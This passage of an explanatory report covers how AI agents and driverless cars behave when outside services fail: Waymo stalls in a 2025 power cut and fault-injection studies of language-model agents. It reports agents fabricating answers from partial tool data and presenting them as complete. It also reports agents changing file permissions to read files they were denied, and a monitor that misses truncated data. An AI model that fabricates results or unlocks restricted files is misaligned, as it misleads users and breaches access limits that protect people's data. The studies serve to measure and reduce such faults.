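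The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. It also accepts that a different administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. The president's executive order of 2 June had described cooperation as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the resulting framework, which left it unclear which models were covered. Operators can estimate p for technical faults from a provider's record, but they have no comparable basis for estimating the chance of another order.

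An organisation can avoid this particular risk by using an open-weight model. The developer publishes the weights, so the organisation can run a copy on its own machines that no supplier can switch off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. That figure covers only one platform, and anyone who uses an open-weight model through OpenRouter still depends on OpenRouter and on whoever runs the model. A benefits office that hosts its own copy avoids sending claims to a new company, but it has to pay for the hardware and keep it running.

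### When a second provider is worth having

A second provider helps with both kinds of interruption. It could have kept an agent working through the August faults and the 18 days in June, and a customer who can leave may also get better terms. But it requires a second contract, a second set of instructions and a second round of tests each time something changes. If the office sends live claims to both providers to keep the backup ready, claimants' data could leak from two companies instead of one. An agent that switches providers automatically can also start deciding claims differently without anyone having chosen that.

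The choice should depend partly on how long the interruption lasts. None of the August incidents in the table lasted more than about seven hours, so a benefits office could have queued its claims and handled them the same day or the next. Eighteen days is too long to make someone wait for rent money. The backup for such decisions does not have to take over within seconds, so the office could test a second model in advance without giving it live claims, let the queue grow for a day, and then have staff check the model's first decisions before sending them out. An agent that sorts incoming email could switch at once, because a misplaced message is easier to correct than a wrongly refused claim.

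## Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Staff can take over from an agent only if there are enough staff. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 San Francisco homes and businesses, nearly a third of those served by the utility PG&E, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis sent the company's remote staff more questions than they could answer promptly, and some taxis waited in the road for a reply.

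The cars use automated driving systems, not language-model agents, so the case doesn't show how often a language model would notice a fault or invent an answer. It is relevant because the cars lost an outside service, the traffic lights, and their fallback was a human team staffed for ordinary days. A dark traffic light is also easy to detect. The cars noticed the failure and asked for help, as a careful designer would want, but they still blocked an ambulance.

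### Four hours without trouble, then a backlog

The power cuts began at about 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The fullest account of the cars is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. In it, Waymo reports that some traffic lights were out as early as noon.

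A Waymo car treats a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo reports no notable problems with this in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed down. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. It had already begun recalling some at 3 pm, because the power cut that prompted the cars' requests had also hit its own buildings.

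Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the remote workers respond to a car's requests with advice, which the driving system can reject, and do not drive the car themselves. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. Staffing on the night of the power cut may have been different.

Waymo's cars handled most of the junctions where the traffic lights were out. They crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company also counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), describe this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area, an average of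 about two stops per car. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so dividing the number of stops by the number of crossings would not give a failure rate.

The car eventually drove on in more than 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks collected 62 cars and that first responders moved two.

### Ambulances, fire crews and buses

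*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street and kept a fire crew from reaching a burning building. Waymo cars blocked public transport seven times, once for 41 minutes.

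During the power cut, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the 911 service was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

The city warns that it cannot always separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Its count is probably too low, because staff have more urgent work in an emergency than writing reports about robotaxis. It records at least four cars that first responders moved, while Waymo knew of two.

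The backlog explains only part of what went wrong. At about 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the requests surged, a Waymo car was in the way of the first fire crew to reach the burning substation. The hotline had also been slow before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

### Why two bad hours can take 18 hours to clear

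Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests per hour, so the figures here are invented. Ten remote workers each handle 12 requests an hour, which makes 120 an hour for the team. On an ordinary day 100 requests an hour come in and the team keeps up. A power cut raises this to 300, and the backlog grows by

300 − 120 = 180 requests an hour

After two hours, 360 requests are waiting. A car that joins the back of the queue at that point will wait three hours. Demand then returns to 100 an hour, but this leaves the team only 20 answers an hour to spare for the backlog:

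360 / (120 − 100) = 18 hours

The recovery takes so long because the team has little spare capacity, which looks like good management on a normal day. Ordinary requests have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked van or roadworks. If 100 requests an hour arrive independently, the hourly number typically varies by about 10 in either direction (the square root of 100), so a capacity of 120 seems comfortable. In a power cut, hundreds of cars send the same request at once, and a manager who plans from ordinary days will not have seen a number like 300.

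| What the operator does | Largest backlog | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 | 18 hours |
| Has 15 workers instead of 10 | 240 | 3 hours |
| Lets the software settle half the requests during the surge | 60 | 3 hours |
| Suspends service after one hour, ending new requests | 180 | 1.5 hours |

Suspending service does best here because the whole team can then work on the backlog. In practice, the cars still have to return to the depot past the same dark signals, so requests would not fall to zero. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended service. That fits a backlog outlasting the surge, but cars returning to the depot could have caused some of the reports.

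The example overstates how long the queue can get, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no further questions, so the queue can't grow beyond the number of cars. It also treats each request as separate, which makes the problem look easier than it was. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that staff may need to free particular cars first. Even after staff answer the second car in a line, it can't move while the first is still waiting.

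### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo's main change lets the company mark a whole region as blacked out, so one decision by a person replaces hundreds of identical ones. Cars in that region then cross junctions with dark signals while making fewer requests for confirmation. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in such cases, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should let it act sooner than it did in December.

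Waymo says it has improved its staffing for surges too, but at a city hearing in March it could not say how many staff it had added. According to SFCTA, it also declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic. SFMTA says the CPUC receives detailed reports on such stops, but the city cannot see them because Waymo claims confidentiality.

The blackout setting deals only with power cuts. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck on 4 July 2026 in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Neither event was a power cut, and there will be others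 that nobody has prepared a setting for. Such events are the best argument for spare human capacity, even though better software would remove more requests per dollar in any emergency that the company had foreseen.

California's new rules mostly concern emergency crews. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the department can limit the size of a fleet. The 30-second requirement comes from a 2024 state law, so the power cut did not prompt it. The announcement mentions no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves.

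San Francisco had asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to address in its rulemaking. In September a commissioner proposed a first decision, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which covers permits, exemptions, airports and similar matters but not resilience in a disaster.

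### Deciding which questions go to a person

The benefits office could build up the same kind of backlog. Suppose its agent handles 500 claims a day and refers 20 doubtful ones to staff, who can review 30. If the income register goes down for a day, all 500 claims become doubtful. Staff review 30 that day, leaving 470. After that, they can review ten extra claims a day, so the backlog takes 47 working days to clear.

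Most of those claims should not have gone to a person. A remote worker at Waymo can look at a junction through the car's cameras and may understand the scene better than the software does, but a benefits officer has no better view of a broken register than the agent has. If a claim lacks only the register's reply, it can wait until the register is back, and the agent can then finish it. The office needs only one person to notice the failure and put all the affected claims on hold.

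Referring a case to a person is worth the delay when that person can find out something the agent cannot, or can take responsibility for a choice the agent should not make. For example, a claimant who faces eviction tomorrow can't wait for the register, but an officer can telephone, ask for a payslip and approve a provisional payment. Such urgent cases should go to the front of the queue, although this makes everyone else wait longer and does not shorten the total backlog. In the robotaxi example, a team that can answer 120 requests an hour could promptly answer the 50 from cars blocking a road, even if 300 arrive in that hour. But the software has to recognise which requests are urgent, and it may get that wrong when it is already failing to interpret the situation correctly.

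Some requests don't need to be answered or queued. An agent about to start an optional task, such as a routine review of a claim already in payment, can choose not to start it.

### A safe stop when stopping does harm

An automated system's final fallback is often to stop, which needs no outside help. Driverless-car companies call the result a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over to the side of the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven such companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that several rely on this when a car cannot reach its remote staff in time. The report points out that this fallback works only if the car can pull over without guidance. A car that has stopped because it cannot work out how to proceed may also be unable to work out how to get to the kerb.

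A car standing still in a junction is unlikely to hit anyone, but stopping there shifted the risk to the people in the delayed ambulance. A stop is safe only if other people can carry on, and designers have to plan for this before the car is in doubt. A car could ask for confirmation while it still has room to pull aside, and could park if no answer comes within a set time. Under either rule, some passengers would lose a ride on days when the answer was only a little late.

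Software agents can also halt at points where stopping does harm. An agent that halts between cancelling one train ticket and buying the next leaves the traveller with none. It should buy the new ticket first or be able to undo the cancellation. When the benefits office's agent halts during the yearly review of a claim, the effect depends on what happens by default. If payments end unless someone renews them, a halt cuts off the claimant's rent money without anyone having decided to do so. Continuing the old payment until staff can look at the claim is safer for the claimant, though the office may then overpay some people and have to reclaim the money.

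### Was asking the right choice?

Waymo has a reasonable reply to its critics. It says it introduced the confirmation requests in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". A wrong move at a junction where the traffic lights are out can kill someone, while a wait usually lasts only a few minutes. Asking for confirmation is sensible when the fleet is small and answers come quickly, and Waymo says it worked during smaller power cuts.

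The same request becomes less cautious as the queue grows. Let p be the chance that crossing without help causes a crash, H the harm from that crash, c the harm from each minute of waiting and w the wait in minutes. If the human's answer removes the risk, asking is better when

p × H > c × w

When the wait goes from half a minute to half an hour, the right-hand side becomes 60 times as large. It may grow even more, because a long line of stopped cars does more damage per minute than a single one. A remote worker's answer also doesn't always remove the risk. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

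But a long queue doesn't make the junction safer to cross, so it doesn't justify crossing on a guess. When both sides of the inequality are large, the better choice is to suspend the service early and keep cars away from such junctions. A single car cannot make that choice, because it has no count of the others waiting. The operator has that information and can set a limit in advance, such as no new trips once the expected wait for an answer passes two minutes. The benefits office could likewise stop its agent from starting new claims when the review queue exceeds what staff can clear in a day. Where the law requires a person to review a decision, the office could not skip that review to shorten the queue.

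## An experiment on what agents answer when a tool fails

In November 2026, Kaynar and colleagues published an experiment that measures how often language-model agents fabricate an answer when a tool fails, and tests several remedies. They used fault injection, which means making tools fail on purpose under controlled conditions to see how a system responds.

### The test environment

The agents worked in RetryRealistic, an isolated environment with real files and databases and a local web server that stood in for online services. In tests where an agent lacked permission to read a file, the operating system blocked the attempt. The agent could retry, try another tool or change its plan, as in ordinary use.

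The environment has eight tools, nine types of fault and 30 multi-step tasks. Some faults show a clear error, such as a denied permission, a login requirement or a network failure. In a fault called "partial success", the tool returns only part of the data and shows no error. The researchers also controlled how long each fault lasted, because a retry can get past a brief fault but not a permanent one.

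The researchers tested four agents, built on a DeepSeek reasoning model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku and two of Meta's Llama models. The agents completed 2,100 runs with faults. The researchers compared the results with known correct answers and classified each run as correct, an honest failure (the agent admitted that it could not get the answer) or a fabrication (it stated a wrong answer as fact).

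An honest failure can be the best possible result, since some faults leave no way to reach the answer. An answer can also count as a fabrication here even if the agent made nothing up, as when it correctly adds up an incomplete list of payments but presents the sum as the full total.

### Results by model and by fault

Across all four agents, 45.6% of runs ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a fabrication. An honest failure comes with a warning, but a fabrication looks like a correct answer to the user. Of the answers that came without a warning, 17.3 / (45.6 + 17.3), or about 28%, were wrong.

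DeepSeek did best, with 68% correct and about 6% fabricated. The two Llama agents got 19% and 33% right. If each agent had the same number of runs, Claude Haiku would have got about 63% right. The highest fabrication rate for any agent was 26%.

The type of fault also made a large difference. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data, about 16% with malformed output, 15.3% when the system denied permission, about 14% after a network error and about 13% when a service demanded a login. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. They may be right, but the margin is small. Fabrication rates differ by about 25 percentage points between partial data and login demands, and by about 20 between the best and worst agents.

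Runs with partial data made up roughly 15% of all runs but a third of all fabrications. DeepSeek, the better agent, fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data, and a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that these were about 70% of all its fabrications. It mostly avoided fabricating when tools failed in other ways.

### The $32,000 answer

In one run, the tool returned only some of the rows, and the agent reported a total of $32,000. The correct total was $48,750, so the agent's answer was about a third too low.

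The benefits office could make the same mistake. Suppose a claimant has two jobs, which pay €900 and €700 a month. The total of €1,600 is above the €1,500 limit, so the office should refuse the claim. If the income register returns only the first job, the agent reads the reply correctly, compares €900 with the limit and approves the claim. Months later, the office may discover the second job and demand the money back from someone who reported everything honestly.

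Cutting a reply short doesn't always mislead an agent. Sethi and colleagues tested replies that were cut off before the value the user had asked for, and under their main prompt the model misreported only 3.5% of these cases. The gap was visible because the reply contained no answer. A shortened list of payments can still look complete, so an agent could mistake its sum for the total.

### Silent ingestion

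Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate answers through what they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts the faulty data as valid the first time it sees them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and then bases its answer on them. This differs from the explanation one might expect, that agents fabricate under pressure after several retries have failed and they still owe the user an answer.

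Part of the evidence comes from counting retries. Agents that retried a failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs. The rate was 11.9% after two retries and 7.0% after three or more. Of the runs with three or more retries, 82.2% ended in an honest failure. About 93% of the fabrications in this comparison came from runs with at most one retry.

This counts against the idea that repeated failure leads agents to invent answers, but it doesn't establish silent ingestion. Runs with at most one retry made up 86% of the comparison. And agents usually retry because they have seen an error, so the runs with many retries probably involved different faults from the runs with few. Agents repeated the affected call in only 55 of the 609 runs with partial-data faults, which is too few to tell whether a second call would have returned the missing rows.

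A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the content of the tool's reply, while keeping the tool, the moment of the fault and its duration the same. The agent received misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or an explicit statement that the data were unavailable. Each version had 324 runs (27 tasks, four models and three repetitions).

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
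|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated answers more than twice as often when a tool returned partial data as when it denied the request. They admitted failure about as often in both cases, so almost all of the extra fabrications replaced correct answers. An agent that knows the data are unavailable can look for another way to answer, and these agents often found one.

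This is good evidence that the content of the reply matters, and it fits silent ingestion well. The effect is clearest in DeepSeek, which fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after an explicit denial. But silent ingestion doesn't explain why agents overall still fabricated in 16.0% of runs after a denial, when there was nothing misleading to accept. The smaller Llama agent did so in 33% of runs, almost as often as with partial data (37%), so it seems to have had a more general problem with giving wrong answers.

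### What reduced fabrication and what increased it

Kaynar and colleagues then added a second program, the Monitor, to check the agent's work, and tried it with and without its last stage. In separate tests, they told the agents to be honest about missing data, or stopped them from writing out their reasoning before acting. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows what share of the answers without a warning were wrong.

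| Condition | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 28% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% | 23% |
| Monitor, code checks only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 20% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 16% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 28.9% | 36% |

The full Monitor did best on both measures, but about one in six of the answers that agents gave under its supervision was wrong.

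### How the Monitor works

The Monitor starts to supervise once an error has appeared. At each later step, a language model receives the task, a record of what the agent has done and some simple counts, such as the number of retries. It can then send the agent advice, up to five times in a run. Its instructions recommend different responses to different faults:

- After a timeout or a locked database, retry once or twice, then switch to another source or report the failure.
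- After a refusal of permission, do not retry. Use another source or report that the data are unavailable.
- If a file does not exist, list the directory to find the right name, and do not invent the contents.
- If data are malformed or partial, retry once and then treat them as unavailable.

When the agent is about to submit an answer, the Monitor checks it in four stages. The first three are ordinary code that, among other things, checks for values that appear in no tool output and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. In the fourth, a language model checks for "goal drift", where the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task. For example, an agent that could not find this year's spending might report last year's.

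If an answer fails a check, the Monitor sends the agent a description of the apparent problem, and the agent may revise the answer once. False alarms therefore do less harm than if the Monitor simply blocked the answer. The recalculation stage handles only simple results such as sums, and it rejected some correct answers where the task asked for a figure derived from a sum, such as a converted total. The researchers therefore think their results, if anything, understate what the Monitor can do.

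The two Llama agents gained most, rising from 19% to 39% correct and from 33% to 55%. Some of that gain may have little to do with checking, because the Monitor uses a strong proprietary model, and a weak agent would probably improve with advice from a stronger model at each step. DeepSeek rose from 67.6% to 73.9% correct with the full Monitor, but scored 66.3% when the researchers switched off the check for goal drift.

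Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Per 100 faulty runs, Haiku admitted failure about 13 more times, in place of about seven fabricated answers and six correct ones. A benefits office with staff to finish the claims would probably accept this tradeoff, but a company that uses an agent to draft internal summaries might not.

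### Why truncated data get past the Monitor

The Monitor was weakest with partial data, where agents fabricated most. It lowered the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The version with only code checks did no better than having no Monitor, with a rate of 40.7%.

The full Monitor never acted in 224 of its 324 runs with partial data, because it starts only after an error and the shortened reply showed none. Starting it earlier would help only partly. Suppose it had examined the case of the claimant whose €700 job was missing from the register's reply. The agent reports an income of €900, which appears in the reply and matches the total recalculated from the one row available. The answer also addresses the office's question. Every check passes, because the checks compare the answer with the data that arrived, and that data left out the €700 job.

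Detecting the gap requires information from outside the reply, such as the number of rows the register should have sent. Such checks belong where data enter the system, before the language model reads them.

### Telling the agent to be honest

The honesty instruction was one sentence added to the agents' prompt, telling them to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value they had not obtained from a tool. With it, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and correct answers fell by less than one percentage point.

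Nearly all of the instruction's benefit came in cases where the agent had already received an error message. Fabrication fell from about 15% to 6% when the system denied permission, from 13% to 7% when a service required a login, and from 14% to 10% after network errors. With partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, so the instruction didn't help. An agent that treats its data as complete doesn't detect a conflict between the instruction and its answer.

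Other wordings have had very different results. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer with a line declaring the retrieval OK or FAILED, and dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Kraishan asked agents to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but they did not notice more faults. The OK or FAILED line may have worked so well because it gives the model an explicit alternative to answering. But most of the failures in that test were visible in the reply, such as a blacked-out value or unreadable text. The line would probably help much less when a row is missing and nothing in the reply shows it.

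### The effect of written reasoning

The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Runs that had ended in an admission of failure now ended in a wrong answer. Fabrication increased in every model and for every type of fault. It increased most when the tool's reply was defective, rising from 38% to 52% with partial data and from 16% to 28% with malformed output.

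The researchers think this happens because writing gives the agent a chance to remark that a result looks incomplete before using it. This explanation is plausible and supports their account of silent ingestion. An operator who turns off written reasoning to save time or money would see no drop in correct answers, so they might not realise that the agent was making more false statements.

A "reasoning model" may not always be the safer choice. Kraishan compared three such models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning versions noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points overall. Kraishan's comparison was between models with different training, whereas the other study removed a step from the same model. Kraishan's measure may also put models that reason in private at a disadvantage, because it leaves out problems that an agent notices but does not mention.

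### Agents that repair their own access

Because the files in RetryRealistic are real, an agent can sometimes remove a fault itself, for example by running a command that changes the permissions of a file it can't read. The researchers blocked such repairs in the main experiment, then allowed them in a separate test on 24 tasks. Allowing repairs raised DeepSeek's share of correct answers after a denied permission from 9.7% to 81.9%, and the smaller Llama agent's from 0% to 4.2%.

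The test counts unlocking the file as recovery. In a real office, somebody may have restricted the file deliberately, perhaps because it contains another claimant's medical records. An agent that can unlock a file it needs can also unlock one it should not read. A high score shows skill, but an operator might reasonably prefer an agent that stopped and reported the refusal. The score also shows how much the low recovery rates in the main experiment depended on what the agents were allowed to do.

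### How far the figures apply

The researchers set out to cause a fault in every one of the 2,100 runs, so 17.3% is not the rate at which agents fabricate in ordinary tasks. To estimate that rate, an operator would also need to know how often its own tools fail and in what way. If faults affected 1% of the benefits office's 500 daily claims, in the same mix as in the experiment, that would be five claims a day and, at the study's average rate, slightly less than one fabrication.

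But if an update to the income register cut every reply short for a day, all 500 claims would be affected. At the rate for partial data, about 190 of them would get a wrong income. Some of those people would still get the right decision, because their true income and the wrong one would fall on the same side of the limit.

The planned fault never fired in 118 runs, and in another 84 it fired but changed nothing. Together these are at most about a tenth of all runs. The agents in these runs were in effect working with good tools, so including them would tend to make recovery look easier than it is.

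A bigger gap in the evidence is that Kaynar and colleagues do not report how each model did in its 90 runs without faults. A weak model can get a sum wrong even when every tool works, and in a run with a fault that error would count as a fabrication. The average of 17.3% therefore probably includes some errors that the faults did not cause. This matters less for the test with different replies, since ordinary mistakes should be about equally common in all three versions.

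Another limit is that none of the four agents used one of the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.2's predecessor is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely to have finished a task. It also reports that, on factual questions without tools, the model declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Neither finding comes from a test with broken tools.

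Newer models would very likely score better than the Llama agents and probably better than DeepSeek. It is harder to guess how much better they would do with partial data. A more capable model may detect that a list ends abruptly, or compare it with another source. But if the register returns only one of two jobs, in the usual format and with no sign of the second, the model cannot tell from that response that anything is missing. The researchers have released their environment and run records, so anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the test.

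## Faults in real tool servers and which agents withstand them

Kaynar and colleagues chose the faults in their experiment themselves, so their results don't show which faults are common. To find out, Iannillo and colleagues studied bug reports from real tool servers, then tested agents against the mix of faults they found.

In September 2025 the researchers collected 1,774 public MCP server projects. From each project they gathered up to 200 recent threads of each type on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users and developers publicly discuss problems. After they removed duplicates, threads in other languages and threads about building the software, 57,240 remained. The language model GPT-4o sorted these by what had gone wrong and how long the fault lasted. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand as a check and report high agreement.

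Most of the threads described no failure. In 13,824 of them the model could identify both the type of failure and its duration, and these form the fault profile:

| Reported failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Explicit error message | 71.2% |
| Wrong or unusable content with no error message | 19.1% |
| Late reply, or none | 9.7% |

Of the faults, 91.3% are permanent, meaning they recur on every call until somebody fixes them. Another 8.0% come and go, and fewer than 1% clear up on their own.

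### Why bug reports overstate lasting faults

Users usually retry a failed call, and if the retry works, they have little reason to report the fault. A fault that happens on every call stops their work, and they can show a developer how to reproduce it.

Suppose a server has 1,000 faults that clear within seconds and ten that last. If users report one in 1,000 of the brief faults and half of the lasting ones, the project receives one report of a brief fault and five of lasting ones. Lasting faults then make up 83% of the reports but only 1% of the faults.

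Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the profile as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail. They cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, in which 61.4% were of the kind that recurs reliably. The comparison gives only weak support, because 61.4% is well below 91.3% and spacecraft software may fail differently from a web service.

The same bias probably hides silent faults, because somebody has to notice a wrong value before reporting it, so their true share could be well above 19.1%. The profile also counts threads, not failed calls. One lasting fault may produce a single thread but ruin thousands of calls, so lasting faults could matter more to an agent than one would expect from their number.

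### A test in which every tool is broken

The researchers built a program called MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and its MCP server. The program can pass on the server's reply unchanged, alter it, delay it by 30 seconds, replace it with an error message or never deliver it. It picks faults at random, in the proportions given in the profile.

The experiment tested two models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks under three conditions, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. MCP-Injector was absent in one condition, present but inactive in another, and active in the third. A separate language model graded the results from 0 to 10.

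Faults in the tool servers cut the average task score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. The agents still finished 93% of the runs with faults, so an operator who counted only finished tasks would have seen little wrong.

The drop is so large partly because of how the test works. When MCP-Injector picked a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every tool on the server from the first call to the last. Permanent faults made up 99.5% of the faults agents encountered. If the fault was an error message, the agent could get no data from its tools, and the best it could do was admit failure.

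The grading gave little credit for admitting a failure. One agent reported that it could not query a map service, offered to try another approach and scored 0 on every measure. Another converted units from memory without calling its tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore shows how much useful work was lost, but not how honestly the agents handled the loss. MCP-Injector also never shortens a reply, so the test omits the partial data that led to most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment.

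In the reasoning records the researchers examined, no agent clearly distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. After all three of its tools had denied it access, one agent wrote that this might be a permission problem and that it could stop, but it kept retrying until it ran out of turns. The longest series of retries was twelve calls in a row to the same failing tool. A circuit breaker would have cut off these attempts after a few failures.

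### What two models can show about size

The two models tested were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which has about six times as many weights. They scored about the same when the tools worked, so the researchers compared how much of its fault-free score each model kept, as a fraction, when the tools failed.

The estimated difference was 0.009, less than one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to +0.37. The agents kept only about 40% of their score on average, so the interval includes large effects in either direction. The experiment found no evidence that the larger model withstands faults better, but it was too imprecise to rule out a difference.

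The larger model also finished fewer of the runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%. About half of that gap existed without faults. Nearly all of the larger model's unfinished runs hit the time limit, and both models ran on the same desktop computer, where a larger model would normally be slower. The gap may therefore be due more to the hardware than to how the model handles errors. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26).

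A more capable model also had little chance to do better in this test, because no model can get data from a server that refuses every call. Two models from one family are enough to show that a sixfold increase in size doesn't guarantee more tolerance of faults, but not to establish a trend. They are also weak evidence about the much stronger models on sale in late 2026.

### Weaker evidence about frameworks

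The three frameworks were LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and a planning loop from MCP-Bench, the test suite that supplied the tasks. They differ in how a run ends. In the MCP-Bench loop, the model writes a new list of tool calls each round. After 68% of failures in that loop, the model's next call went to a different tool. In the other two, the run ends as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. After 44% of failures in LangChain and 49% in the Agents SDK, the model gave its final answer without making another call.

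Agents built with LangChain lost the fewest points. On a 10-point scale, agents using the MCP-Bench loop lost 0.93 points more than LangChain agents (p = 0.048), and those using the Agents SDK lost 0.84 more (p = 0.074). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the framework had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. A common correction for making two comparisons halves that threshold to 0.025, and neither difference would then be significant.

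The MCP-Bench agents also made more calls and so encountered more faults, 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 in LangChain. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

### One bad reply at a time

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a milder test. Its program, also called AgentCheck, records an agent's normal run, then repeats it with one tool reply changed. When the agent repeats any of its other calls, the program returns the recorded reply, so a difference between the runs can be traced to the fault. The test has twelve types of fault, with ten scenarios each.

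| Agent's model | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Malicious content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both setups | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

The bad data were out of date, contradictory, empty or about a different question, and came without an error message. They caused 105 of the 137 failures across the five setups, or 77%. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the altered reply gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year in a separate field. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current, while the other two gave the current figure of about 1.43 billion.

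Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis. But the finding agrees with Kraishan's result that agents notice explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 with two different agent frameworks. This is weak evidence that the framework doesn't matter a great deal, but it comes from only one model, and the two frameworks might differ more when a fault lasts.

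The researchers then gave the Llama agent, the weakest of the five, a program that retries failed calls. The agent had passed three of ten timeout scenarios and now passed all ten. The same happened with denied permissions, although retrying doesn't normally overcome a denial. It worked here because AgentCheck changes only one call, so the second attempt reached a working tool. A retry would almost never have helped against MCP-Injector's permanent faults.

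How well retrying works in practice therefore depends on how many faults clear by themselves. Bug reports are a poor guide to that, but an operator can find out by logging which of its own retries succeed. Retrying didn't help with out-of-date data, because no error triggered a retry. The agent passed four of those scenarios before retrying was added and three after.

### Choosing a remedy for each fault

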